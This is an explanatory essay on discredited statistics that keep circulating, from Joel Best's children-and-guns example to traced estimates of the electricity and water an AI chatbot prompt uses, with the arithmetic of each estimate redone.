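# Zombie statistics: discredited numbers that keep circulating, including about AI

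## What is a zombie statistic, and why does it survive correction?

A zombie statistic is a number that people keep repeating after someone has refuted it or shown that it has no basis. Campaigners, journalists, officials and academics all repeat such numbers about crime, poverty, household bills and, more recently, artificial intelligence, often in good faith. Much of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from Joel Best, a sociologist at the University of Delaware. His prime example is a sentence about children and guns.

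The Children's Defense Fund, an American charity, wrote in its 1994 yearbook that the number of American children killed by guns each year had doubled since 1950. A 1995 journal article changed this to "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." A graduate student then copied that sentence and its footnote into the opening of a dissertation prospectus. Best (2001), who sat on the student's committee, recalls in *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics* that he assumed the student had miscopied the sentence until he found the same words in the journal. He wrote to the article's author, who named the charity as the source.

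The two sentences differ by only a few words, but the numbers they imply differ by about thirteen orders of magnitude. Suppose that one child died in 1950. Doubling every year gives 2ⁿ deaths n years later, so 1,024 in 1960 and 32,768 in 1965. By comparison, the FBI counted 9,960 criminal homicides in the whole country in 1965, including adults. The annual figure passes a million in 1970 and a billion in 1980. By 1987 it is 137 billion, which is more people than have ever lived, and by 1995, when the article came out, it is about 35 trillion. The article's author reworded the claim without working out what the new wording meant, the editor accepted it, and the student trusted the journal.

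The charity's own claim that deaths had doubled was far better, though less alarming than it sounds. The American population grew by about 73% over the same period, so deaths per person rose by roughly 16%. Best also asked who counted as a child (some of the charity's figures on violence included everyone under 25) and whether the deaths included suicides and accidents.

### How numbers go bad

Best separates numbers that are born bad, because they rest on guesses or dubious data, from "mutant statistics", whose meaning someone garbled in repeating them. The gun sentence is a mutant statistic. The Christian Science Monitor's *89 percent enjoyed this review* (2001) highlights another of Best's cases, a number born bad. Anti-stalking groups estimated that 200,000 people were being regularly harassed, and within months people were repeating the estimate as fact, with no method or meaningful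 attribution. Best lists the usual causes as bad guesses, deceptive definitions, confusing questions and biased samples.

To guard against these problems, Best recommends asking who created a figure, why, and how. He thinks everyone who brings a number to public attention wants to achieve something by it, including people we agree with, so asking why is not an accusation.

In *Damned Lies and Statistics*, the 2001 book the essay comes from, Best also sorts readers into four kinds. The awestruck treat numbers as a kind of magic they need not understand. The naive, by far the largest group, take them at face value. The cynical assume that any number is probably a lie, and so learn nothing from the good ones. The critical accept that every statistic involves compromises over definitions, measurements and samples, and ask whether the flaws are bad enough to make it unfit for the use at hand.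 They cannot trace every number they meet, but they hold off believing an interesting one until they know more. People who read a lot of debunkings risk becoming cynical, because someone who has just learned that one famous number is bogus can easily start dismissing sound ones too.

Best's *Stat-Spotting* (2008, revised 2013) turns the approach into a field guide. Its most useful addition is the benchmark check, which compares a claimed number with a known quantity to see whether the claim is possible. The book's publisher gives the example of a claim that husbands and boyfriends batter four million American women to death each year. Only about two and a half million Americans, men and women, died of all causes in 2008, so the claim can be rejected without tracing its source. The check rules out only impossible numbers, so a number that is wrong by a factor of two or three will usually pass.

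The same book contains Best's remark that a bad statistic is "harder to kill than a vampire", which Times Higher Education's *Stat-spotting* (2008), a review, quotes with approval. The term "zombie statistic" came from elsewhere. The earliest example in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, is from 1996 and concerns the exclusionary rule, under which American courts refuse evidence that the police obtained illegally. In it, a legal writer complained that an opponent had revived an old claim that as many as 30% of drug arrests were lost because of search problems. The claim came from a 1982 National Institute of Justice study, and a Supreme Court justice had cited it. The writer had already debunked it thirteen years earlier, in 1983, apparently in *A Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)*, which called the study's claim of a "major impact" on felony arrests misleading.

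Writers have since used the word more broadly. In *Zombie Economics*, the economist John Quiggin (2010) applied it to ideas that keep coming back after being refuted. Hern (2012), in *The birth of a zombie statistic*, used it for the boast that Britain had "record numbers of people in work", which he called meaningless. Such records are routine when a population is growing, but the number was true, so unlike the ideas Quiggin described, it could not be refuted.

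### Mythical numbers

The idea is older than the phrase "zombie statistic". In a 1971 essay in *The Public Interest*, Max Singer described what he called mythical numbers, accepted figures that nobody has properly derived. Tufte (2006) reprints the essay in full in *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*. He had used it for years to teach students at Princeton and Yale about evidence in policy.

Singer challenged the belief that heroin addicts in New York City stole two to five billion dollars in property a year. People usually reached such figures by multiplication. If 100,000 addicts each spend $30 a day, they need about $1.1 billion a year. A fence, the dealer who buys stolen goods, pays a quarter of their value or less, so the addicts must steal $4 billion to $5 billion. Each step looks reasonable, but the calculation assumes that theft pays for all the heroin. Singer pointed out that drug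 dealing and prostitution paid for a large part of it.

He then came at the question from the other side. Addicts cannot steal more than all thieves together steal, so how much is that?

- Shoplifters might take 1% of the city's $15 billion in retail sales, or $150 million.
- Burglars might hit one in five of 2.5 million households and take $200 each time, or $100 million.
- Muggers might rob one person in ten, which makes 800,000 robberies, and take $100 each time, or $80 million.

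That comes to $330 million even if addicts commit all of these crimes. Singer wrote "some $300 million" and thought $250 million was a better estimate of the addicts' share, though perhaps still too high. His inputs were also guesses, as he said, but he chose them so that the original claim would still be wrong if they were off by a factor of two.

The essay is a classic warning about unchecked numbers, but at least two editors reprinted it with a multiplication error. Tufte's text and an earlier reprint in The Arizona Skeptic (1992) both give the robbery figure as $8 million, although 800,000 times $100 is $80 million. The essay's conclusion holds with either figure.

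Thirteen years after Singer, Reuter's *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1984) found that the problem persisted. Common estimates of the number of heroin addicts and of their crimes implied that addicts committed more of certain property crimes than actually took place. Reuter, an economist, was more interested in why government agencies kept producing such numbers. He thought the main reason was that almost no policy depended on the number of addicts. Everyone already agreed that the drug problem was big, so a wrong count led to no visibly wrong decisions. He also argued that the public expects a government to know more than it does, that scholars took no systematic interest, and that there is "strong interest in keeping the number high and none in keeping it correct", a line quoted in Points' *The Forgotten Drug War*.

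### Why corrections fail

Much of Reuter's account of drug statistics also applies to causes with better intentions. The Story Exchange reports that Kathryn Moeller of Stanford University tried to trace a popular claim in development work, that an educated girl reinvests 90% of her income in her family, compared with 35% for a boy. She found institutions citing one another and no research behind the claim. Each citation made the figure look better supported, and none of the institutions had a reason to check it. Such figures may not stay useful to a cause for long. The Population Reference Bureau, in *Do women really own less than 2 percent of the world's land?*, quotes the development economist Cheryl Doss, who warns that advocates who use unsupported data lose credibility and the means to measure whether anything has improved.

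One successful complaint about a statistic in the British press is unusually well documented because the complainant kept notes. In June 2011 the *Daily Mail* ran a front page on a "hidden green tax" in fuel bills. Its source was Benny Peiser, director of a climate-sceptic think tank, who suggested that green measures added 15 to 20%, or up to £200, to household energy bills. Other newspapers repeated the figure. *Zombie stats* (Hunt, 2012) recounts that the climate website Carbon Brief saw that the figure was well above other estimates and had no reference, and complained to the Press Complaints Commission, the industry's regulator at the time.

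In September the *Mail* printed a correction saying that environmental costs made up no more than 9%, according to Ofgem, the energy regulator. A few days later its sister paper, the *Mail on Sunday*, repeated the old claim, and then used the £200 figure again while the commission was considering that complaint. It published its own correction in November. Carbon Brief had heard that the papers' databases would carry a warning against reuse, but on 15 January 2012 a *Mail on Sunday* column again told readers that green charges made up about 20% of their bills, when Ofgem's latest figure for social and environmental costs together was 7%.

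Hunt was writing for the organisation that made the complaint, so the exasperation is partisan, but the newspapers published the corrections themselves. The corrections evidently did not reach, or did not stop, a columnist at the same company. The original claim ran as a front-page headline and was repeated in several papers, and there is no reason to think most of its readers saw the retraction.

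A false claim can keep influencing people even after they read a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Participants read an invented news report, such as one about a waterworks that shuts down because a company dumped chemicals. The report later withdraws the accusation, but many participants still blame the company.

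*Enhancing misinformation correction* reports an experiment with 876 participants whose average opinion on an issue started near neutral, at 4.08, rose to 4.82 after they read false information, and fell back to 4.62 after a retraction. The retraction undid a little over a quarter of the shift, leaving opinion about half a standard deviation from where it started (d = 0.52). Forgetting the correction does not fully explain this kind of lasting effect. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, 27% of the people who got a plain correction remembered it accurately and still relied on the false claim at least once when answering questions.

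Other studies find a much smaller effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still influenced people after it was corrected, but only slightly on average (r = –.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1).

Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science were "on average, not successful". The effect was d = 0.19, which they could not distinguish from zero, and it fell to 0.11 after they fixed some coding errors. But this average combines how far a correction moves people away from the false claim, counted as positive, with how much of the false belief remains, counted as negative. A correction that removes exactly half of the false belief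 therefore scores zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to telling a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had no effect. Simmons separated the two measurements and got d = 0.48 for correction and –0.39 for persistence, but told readers not to cite either number because the underlying studies are too unlike one another. The two numbers show little beyond the direction of each effect.

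Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They added that 18 of the 52 papers citing it (35%) had repeated the claim that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that by "debunking" they meant removing a false belief, not just weakening it, and that most experiments measure only one of the two effects. They put the correction effect alone at d = 0.39. They also checked the citing papers again and found only six that made the mistake. The counts differ partly because Chan and Albarracín's table marks the charge as unverified for some papers that do describe debunking as ineffective, on the grounds that those papers were referring to the pooled effect.

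The critics seem right on the main point, and the original pair now say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. Corrections help the people who read them, but some of the false claim's influence remains, and how much is disputed. In these experiments, everyone in the corrected group gets the correction, whereas a newspaper can't ensure that everyone who saw an error will see its correction. Wording probably matters less than reach, since Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, found little difference between the formats they tested in four experiments.

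### Four ways for a number to be wrong

"Debunked" covers several different faults, and they call for different repairs.

Some figures were false or baseless from the start. In the early 1950s a United States Senate committee put the annual take from gambling at $20 billion. Singer quotes a staff member who admitted that the committee had no real idea and had picked a number between one source's $12 billion and another's $30 billion. Such a number has no better original to restore, so the only options are to drop it or do a real count.

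A garbled figure does have a sound original, as the gun sentence did, and can be corrected by restoring the wording. An out-of-date figure was right when someone measured it. If a newspaper had printed Ofgem's 9% in January 2012, its only mistake would have been using an old number.

Debunkers most often mishandle figures that are merely uncertain. Best's example is the number of homeless Americans, which might have been 300,000 or 3 million when he wrote. Nobody had refuted either number, so neither was a zombie, but anyone who quoted one as settled was misleading people.

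A single number can go through several of these conditions, as when a careful estimate goes out of date and somebody then misquotes it. With the bottle of water that a chatbot prompt supposedly uses, or the share of AI researchers who see a serious chance of human extinction, the fault may lie in the original work, in its age, or only in the retelling.

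## How is a statistic traced to its source, and where does the "ten Google searches" figure lead?

The provenance of a number is the chain of sources that leads from a quotation of it back to the measurement, calculation or guess behind it. Anyone with some patience and a search engine can usually follow that chain. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the exact claim, with its unit, its date and what it covers. Nobody can check "AI uses ten times more energy", but "a ChatGPT request used 2.9 watt-hours in early 2023" is specific enough.
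2. Follow each citation back to whoever measured, calculated or guessed the number. If a source only cites another source, keep going.
3. Compare the wording at every link, which is how mutant statistics come to light.
4. Redo the arithmetic.
5. Run a benchmark check.
6. Look for corrections and newer figures.
7. If something is still unclear, ask the author, as Best did about the gun sentence.

It takes nearly all of these steps to trace the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so 3 Wh would run a 10-watt LED bulb for 18 minutes.

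### From the newspapers to a 2009 blog post

By mid-2024 the claim was widespread in the press, which attributed it to various respectable organizations. Axios' *AI data center demand poised to juice U.S. power needs* (2024) presented it as a "stunning stat" from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit that does research for the power industry. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited EPRI and Goldman Sachs. Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030* credited the International Energy Agency. A reader who saw all three could easily have taken them for independent confirmation.

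EPRI had not measured anything. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) lists 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request and 0.3 Wh for a Google search among its key messages, and its other numbers point to where these came from. They include 3.96 Wh for a request to BLOOM, an open language model, and 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for a Google search with AI built in. All of them match de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a four-page commentary in the journal *Joule*. (EPRI's chart also turns a firm called New Street Research into "New State Research", the sort of slip that creeps in when people copy numbers.)

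Alex de Vries, a doctoral student in Amsterdam already known for his work on the energy use of cryptocurrencies, had arrived at roughly 3 Wh in two ways. One was to multiply 0.3 Wh, the energy Google had once given for a search, by ten. The factor of ten came from John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who had told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model likely cost ten times more than a keyword search.

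De Vries's other calculation started from an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT. At 6.5 kilowatts each, they would use about 564,000 kilowatt-hours a day. ChatGPT was answering an estimated 195 million requests a day, which works out at 2.9 Wh per request. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every server runs at full power around the clock, so de Vries wrote "at most, 2.9 Wh". EPRI repeated the figure without "at most".

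The search figure in the "ten Google searches" comparison is older and less well supported. It comes from a blog post (Google, 2009) rebutting a claim that a typical search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. Google put the figure at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, including background work such as building the search index, but did not show how it calculated this. The company had an interest in a low number, and its figure was already 14 years old when de Vries used it.

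A benchmark check doesn't help much here. ChatGPT's users were sending about a billion messages a day by early 2025. At 3 Wh each, those messages would take a steady 125 megawatts, and EPRI notes that a new data centre commonly has a capacity of 100 to 1,000 megawatts. The claim is possible, so the only way to test it is to look at how de Vries and SemiAnalysis derived it.

De Vries did check a different number well against a benchmark. Putting ChatGPT-style AI into every Google search would have used as much electricity as Ireland. But it would also have needed 512,821 servers, and Nvidia, which dominated the market, was expected to deliver only 100,000 that year. Partly for that reason, he called such rapid adoption unlikely.

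### Did Hennessy mean money or electricity?

Hennessy almost certainly meant money. The Reuters story, also available as Inquirer Business' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), is about the expense of running chatbots. His comparison directly follows a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT cost a couple of cents or more per conversation. The sentence with the comparison ends by saying that fine-tuning will help reduce "the expense" quickly. Two paragraphs later, the story cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that a Google search costs roughly a fifth of a cent. Two cents is ten times that, so the ratio fits money rather well, although a conversation can contain several exchanges. The story mentions electricity in one sentence, as a further cost on top of the chips.

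De Vries put the words "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search" in quotation marks and attributed them to Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, but they are the reporters' paraphrase. The article doesn't give Hennessy's exact words, so checking what he said would mean asking him or the reporters. De Vries also treated the cost ratio as a ratio of electricity use, which would be valid only if electricity made up the same share of the cost of a search and of a chatbot's answer. Nothing in the article suggests that it does.

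This invalidates the multiplication, but it weakens the claim less than one might expect, because the 2.9 Wh that EPRI and the newspapers repeated comes from the server calculation. Dividing 2.9 by 0.3 gives 9.7 without relying on Hennessy.

The server calculation has a different weakness, which is that it assumes unusually long answers. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) examined SemiAnalysis's assumption of 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output for each request. Tokens, the units in which language models process text, average about three-quarters of a word, so the assumed answer was about 1,500 words long. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the average answer was under 300 tokens.

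De Vries had also cited BLOOM's 3.96 Wh as support. That figure was measured, but on a research system that handled few requests and did not process them in batches, which commercial services do to save energy.

### What does a prompt use now?

Epoch AI, a research group, redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. For each token it writes, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter (an internal value used for that token). Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token answer, which makes 10¹⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip could do that in a tenth of a second at maximum speed, but Epoch AI thought 10% of that speed was realistic, which raises the time to about one second. The chip draws about 1,050 watts on average, including its share of the power used by the server and the building, so the answer uses roughly 0.3 Wh.

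Later figures for ordinary text prompts are close to this. In 2025, Altman put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh but gave no method, and Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median prompt to its Gemini assistant. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for the largest models, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The most recent compilation, *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), is a database of 134 published estimates. It gives 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. The 3 Wh figure is therefore about ten times too high for a short question.

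Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI, and outsiders have few ways to check it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, and the average was about 40 out of 100. Computing power was among the topics they disclosed least about.

The newer numbers also come with conditions that people could easily drop when repeating them. A median describes the middle prompt, and a few long answers can pull the average well above it. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a billion queries a day would need 0.7 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.7 Wh each, which is more than twice their median. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which most of the other estimates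 leave out.

People also use AI for much more than short questions now, and energy use varies between tasks by far more than the error in the old figure.

| Use | Estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | Bahi |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | Bahi |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | Bahi |
| Question with about 200 pages of input | 40 | none given | Epoch AI |

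By coincidence, 2.9 Wh is now a fair estimate for a chat about a long document. The figure for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, is less well supported than it looks, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

Coding agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, use much more energy still. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from the agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 Wh per prompt. The token counts were exact, but he used published factors to convert them to energy, and his range is 60 to 290 Wh. Bahi's database also lists 150 Wh for a coding-agent task, but Hausfather is one of its only two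 sources on agents, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

Hausfather's number has already been misreported. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reported that his median prompt used around "150 kilowatt-hour". The figure is an average, not a median, and it should be in watt-hours, so the reported amount is a thousand times too large. At that rate, eight weeks of his prompts would have used as much electricity as 16 American homes do in a year. The article's sentence also correctly gives the figure as 600 times a chatbot query, so the reporter could have caught the mistake by multiplying the energy used by a chatbot query by 600.

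### How widely had the press repeated it?

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far the 3 Wh claim had spread. They searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and read 100 of the articles that came up, all published by 11 April 2025. Of these, 53% gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. Another 22% gave some other precise figure for a query, often as a comparison with households or light bulbs, and the team thought these figures probably came from the same 3 Wh. In total, 75% passed on an energy figure without mentioning its uncertainty or, in some cases, its source. Only 5% explicitly called for caution or transparency.

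This was a single search for one phrase on one date. Google selected and ranked the articles, and that phrase mostly brings up articles about ChatGPT's energy use. The result is therefore weak evidence about coverage of AI in general, and "three-quarters of news stories about AI" would itself be a mutant statistic. One member of the team did the media analysis, and the paper doesn't mention a second reader checking the sorting. The search also came before Altman and Google published their figures, though two months after Epoch AI's estimate. Still, 53 out of 100 is a lot for a number that hardly anyone had traced, and modest errors in the sorting wouldn't change that.

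### Five cars, and a tenth of the world's emissions

Nine of the 100 articles also repeated an older claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and others, which estimated the emissions from several kinds of language-model work. The five-car figure, 284 tonnes, was for a neural architecture search, an automated process that tries many model designs to find a good one. The same paper estimated that one ordinary training run emits 26 pounds, or about 12 kilograms. One of its authors tweeted a table that included the five-car figure, and *MIT Technology Review*, *Forbes* and others reported it. People then mistook it for the footprint of training any AI model.

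The five-cars figure was far too high for ordinary training in 2019, but it is too low for the largest recent models. Luccioni and colleagues compare it with 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 models, 40 times as much. That total, for which they cite the Llama 3.1 model card, covers a whole family of models. The largest single model in their appendix, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accounts for 8,930 tonnes, or about 31 times the five-cars figure. They also write that recent reports for language models "typically exceed" the five-cars figure, although only four of the eleven models in the appendix do. They picked those eleven to show the range, so we can't tell from them what is typical.

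The original estimate was also wrong for the search it described. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google, which had run the search, reported that 284 tonnes was 88 times too high, largely because the search had tested candidate designs on a small model. *Misinformation by Omission*, which Strubell wrote with Luccioni and two others, cites Patterson's paper for other purposes but leaves out this correction.

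Some bad numbers make AI look better. One popular claim is that AI could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which introduced the figure with the words "Research shows". They found no published calculation, only an explanation that the estimate drew on the firm's experience with its clients. The firm's second report, which Google commissioned in 2023, described some of the projects but did not show how they led to a global figure.

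Such a calculation would have to estimate what emissions would have been without AI and account for people using more of whatever AI makes cheaper. The figure may be roughly right, but for now it is a mythical number in Singer's sense.

### Debunkings need tracing too

Debunkers of the 3 Wh claim have told only parts of its history. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to Hennessy's remark and object that he had no connection with OpenAI. They don't mention that he was talking about money, or that de Vries had a second calculation, which Epoch AI's explanation of the error covers. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, credits the 2.9 Wh to EPRI, which took it from de Vries. He also repeats the new comparison, that a ChatGPT query uses about the same energy as a Google search, but adds the necessary warning that the search figure comes from a single 2009 blog post.

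Debunkings can contain small mistakes too. Luccioni and colleagues write that the 2023 consultancy report came out ahead of COP26, but that climate summit took place in 2021. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, but others could repeat it.

The Norwegian social scientist Ole Bjørn Rekdal described a more serious case in *Academic urban legends* (2014). Many academics had heard that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point that made its iron content look ten times higher than it was. They liked to tell the story as a warning about careless use of sources. One of them told it in a 1995 journal article on how inadequate citation spreads false data, citing a 1981 piece in the *British Medical Journal* by the physician Terence Hamblin, who had given no source. The criminologist Mike Sutton had already searched for the misplaced decimal point and found no evidence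 that it existed.

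## Does an AI prompt use a bottle of water?

The original estimate was a bottle of water for many prompts. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated that GPT-3, which OpenAI developed into the first ChatGPT, consumed 500 ml for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. In September 2024 the *Washington Post* reported 519 ml for a single 100-word email written by GPT-4, a later model. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, co-wrote the paper and also supplied the *Post*'s number.

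### What the formula counts

Most of this water never enters a data centre. On-site water cools the servers, often by evaporating in a tower outside, while off-site water goes to the power plants that supply the electricity. Li and colleagues added the two together. They counted consumption, the part of the water that does not return to its source. Withdrawal, which is everything taken from the source, would be far larger, because American power plants withdraw about 44 litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and consume only about 3. The formula is:

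water = server energy × (on-site litres per kWh + overhead factor × off-site litres per kWh)

The overhead factor is the electricity the whole building uses divided by the electricity its servers use. It multiplies only the off-site rate, because power plants also supply the cooling equipment, whereas data centres report on-site water per kWh of server energy.

For Microsoft's average American data centre, the on-site rate was 0.55 litres, the off-site rate 3.142 litres and the overhead factor 1.17. Li and colleagues assumed that a request with up to 800 words of input and an answer of 150 to 300 words used 0.004 kWh.

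- On site: 0.004 × 0.55 = 0.0022 litres, or 2.2 ml.
- Off site: 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.142 = 0.0147 litres, or 14.7 ml.

The total is 16.9 ml per response, so a bottle covers about 30 responses. Only 13% of that water is used in the data centre. In the paper's table, the same request used 7.1 ml in Ireland and 47.5 ml in Washington State, so a bottle covers about 10 to 70 responses, depending on location.

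The weakest input is the energy estimate. OpenAI had said that GPT-3 needed around 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages, and Li and colleagues assumed that each request used as much as one page, or 0.004 kWh (4 Wh). They called this conservative, since tests of a model of similar size pointed to 0.016 kWh. But it is more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for an answer from GPT-4o. With 0.3 Wh, the formula gives a little over 1 ml of water per answer.

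Part of the off-site water is also in dispute. Reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation, and Li and colleagues follow a common convention by counting that loss as water used to generate electricity. Washington State gets about 65% of its power from dams, which is why its figure is so high. Andy Masley objects in *I might have found the specific way* that the reservoirs would lose the same water whether or not a data centre used the power. He calculates that leaving out this evaporation would reduce the Washington figure to about 5.5 ml and cut the off-site water for an average American prompt by about half. He is right that one more prompt does not increase the evaporation. The convention divides the water lost in generating electricity among everyone who uses it, but few readers of a per-prompt figure will understand it that way.

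### How the bottle shrank to one email

For the *Post*, Ren apparently used the same method with an energy input of 140 Wh for one email, 35 times the GPT-3 value. The full formula gives 592 ml for 140 Wh. Without the overhead factor it gives 517 ml, which is close to the *Post*'s 519 ml, so he probably left the factor out, perhaps because the 140 Wh already allowed for it.

The result therefore depends on the 140 Wh figure, and Ren has not published how he arrived at it. In 2026 Masley, who told WIRED he was "just some guy" and not an expert, tried to work out how from a podcast Ren had appeared on.

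1. Ren said that writing two emails with GPT-4 took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. That is about 273 Wh, or 137 Wh per email.
2. He said he had extrapolated from small open models to GPT-4's rumoured size of 1.8 trillion parameters. One model he mentioned was Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion.
3. Ren's team had elsewhere estimated that Llama-3-70B used 17 Wh to write 500 words. In proportion, a 150-word email would take 5.1 Wh.
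4. GPT-4 was supposedly 25.7 times as large, and 25.7 × 5.1 is 131 Wh.

This is a plausible guess about an unpublished method. Ren had mentioned emails of 100 to 200 words, and Masley used the middle of that range. The same steps give 87 Wh for 100 words and 175 Wh for 200, so the close match depends partly on his choice of length.

If the reconstruction is right, Masley thinks the figure was 50 to 250 times too high. According to the leak that gave GPT-4's size, GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. About 280 billion would have been active, so scaling by the full 1.8 trillion overstates the energy roughly sixfold. The Llama measurements came from a research set-up, and researchers at Microsoft later found that such estimates can overstate energy in commercial use by 4 to 20 times. Masley adds a factor of 1.5 for the way Ren's team scaled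 the measurements up to a 500-word page, and another 1.5 because the *Post* applied a figure for about 150 words to a 100-word email. Multiplying the four factors gives 54 to 270.

Masley's reconstruction should not include the factor for the 500-word page. He objects that Ren's team overestimated the page's energy use by assuming that energy rises in proportion to length. But his reconstruction then uses the same assumption to scale the page down to an email, which cancels the error. Without that factor, the range is 36 to 180. OpenAI has never confirmed the leak, and Masley says the factors are not perfectly independent.

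A simpler check also shows that 140 Wh was far too high, even for 2024. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so one email would have occupied a whole server for about 50 seconds. In practice, a server works on many prompts at once and answers each within seconds. Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how far off the figure was.

Ren told Knowable Magazine that the estimate was outdated because models had become more efficient. In May 2026 he wrote to Masley that it was "time-specific" and "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT". According to Masley, Ren now estimates that an average chatbot prompt uses about 15 ml of water, 5 ml of it on site. That corresponds to about 3.5 Wh of electricity at the average American rates in his paper. This is ten times the recent estimates for a short question, so he may have had longer answers or less efficient data centres in mind.

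Masley maintains that the estimate was wrong from the start, and the server check supports him. But he has overstated how far Ren has changed his view. In a July interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he said that Ren no longer agreed with the statistic "at all", which is stronger than what Ren himself said.

The bottle figure still circulates. Crouse's *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (2024) and Thier's *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT* (2025) repeated it when it was fairly new. Masley says the fact-checking site Snopes did too. But ECOticias published *A 100-word email written with ChatGPT may use about 17.6 fluid ounces* on 11 June 2026, two weeks after Ren's email became public. An undated leaflet from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey gives both the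 bottle figure and the 140 Wh figure.

People repeating the figure have also introduced new errors. Thier describes 16 million people as one in ten US residents, which would make the country's population 160 million. A summary of Space Daily's *AI queries consume significant water resources* attributes the 519 ml to Ren's peer-reviewed paper, which estimated about a thirtieth as much for GPT-3.

### Google's five drops

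The best-known small figure comes from Google, where Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant consumed 0.26 ml of water, about five drops, in May 2025. They measured the energy in working data centres, so their figure is better evidence than outsiders' estimates, which rest on assumptions, but it is narrower than "a prompt uses five drops" suggests.

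"Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale" starts from 0.24 Wh per prompt, subtracts 0.02 Wh for building overhead and multiplies the rest by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average on-site rate for the data centres that run Google's language models. These rounded inputs give 0.25 ml. The calculation excludes off-site water, the energy used to train the model, and image and video generation.

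The "median" is also unusual. Several models answer Gemini prompts, and Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and took the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They wanted a typical value that a few energy-intensive prompts could not distort, so you can't get Google's total by multiplying 0.26 ml by the number of prompts.

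Google called its figure "orders of magnitude less" than earlier estimates, including 50 ml from Ren's work. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports objections from Ren and from Alex de Vries-Gao, who produced the 3 Wh estimate under the name Alex de Vries. Both complained that Google had compared its median with their averages, and Ren also complained that it had left out off-site water. The 50 ml was the top of Ren's range and was mostly off-site water. The comparable number in his paper is 2.2 ml of on-site water for an average American data centre, about eight times Google's figure.

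Ren's accusation that Google was hiding information goes too far, because the study defines its water figure near the beginning as water for cooling. Masley makes this point in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* and adds the water used by power plants, which the study left out. Using an average of 4.52 litres per kWh for the plants that supply American data centres, he gets a total of 1.62 ml. But he rounded 0.24 Wh up to 0.3, and the unrounded figure gives about 1.35 ml, or 27 drops.

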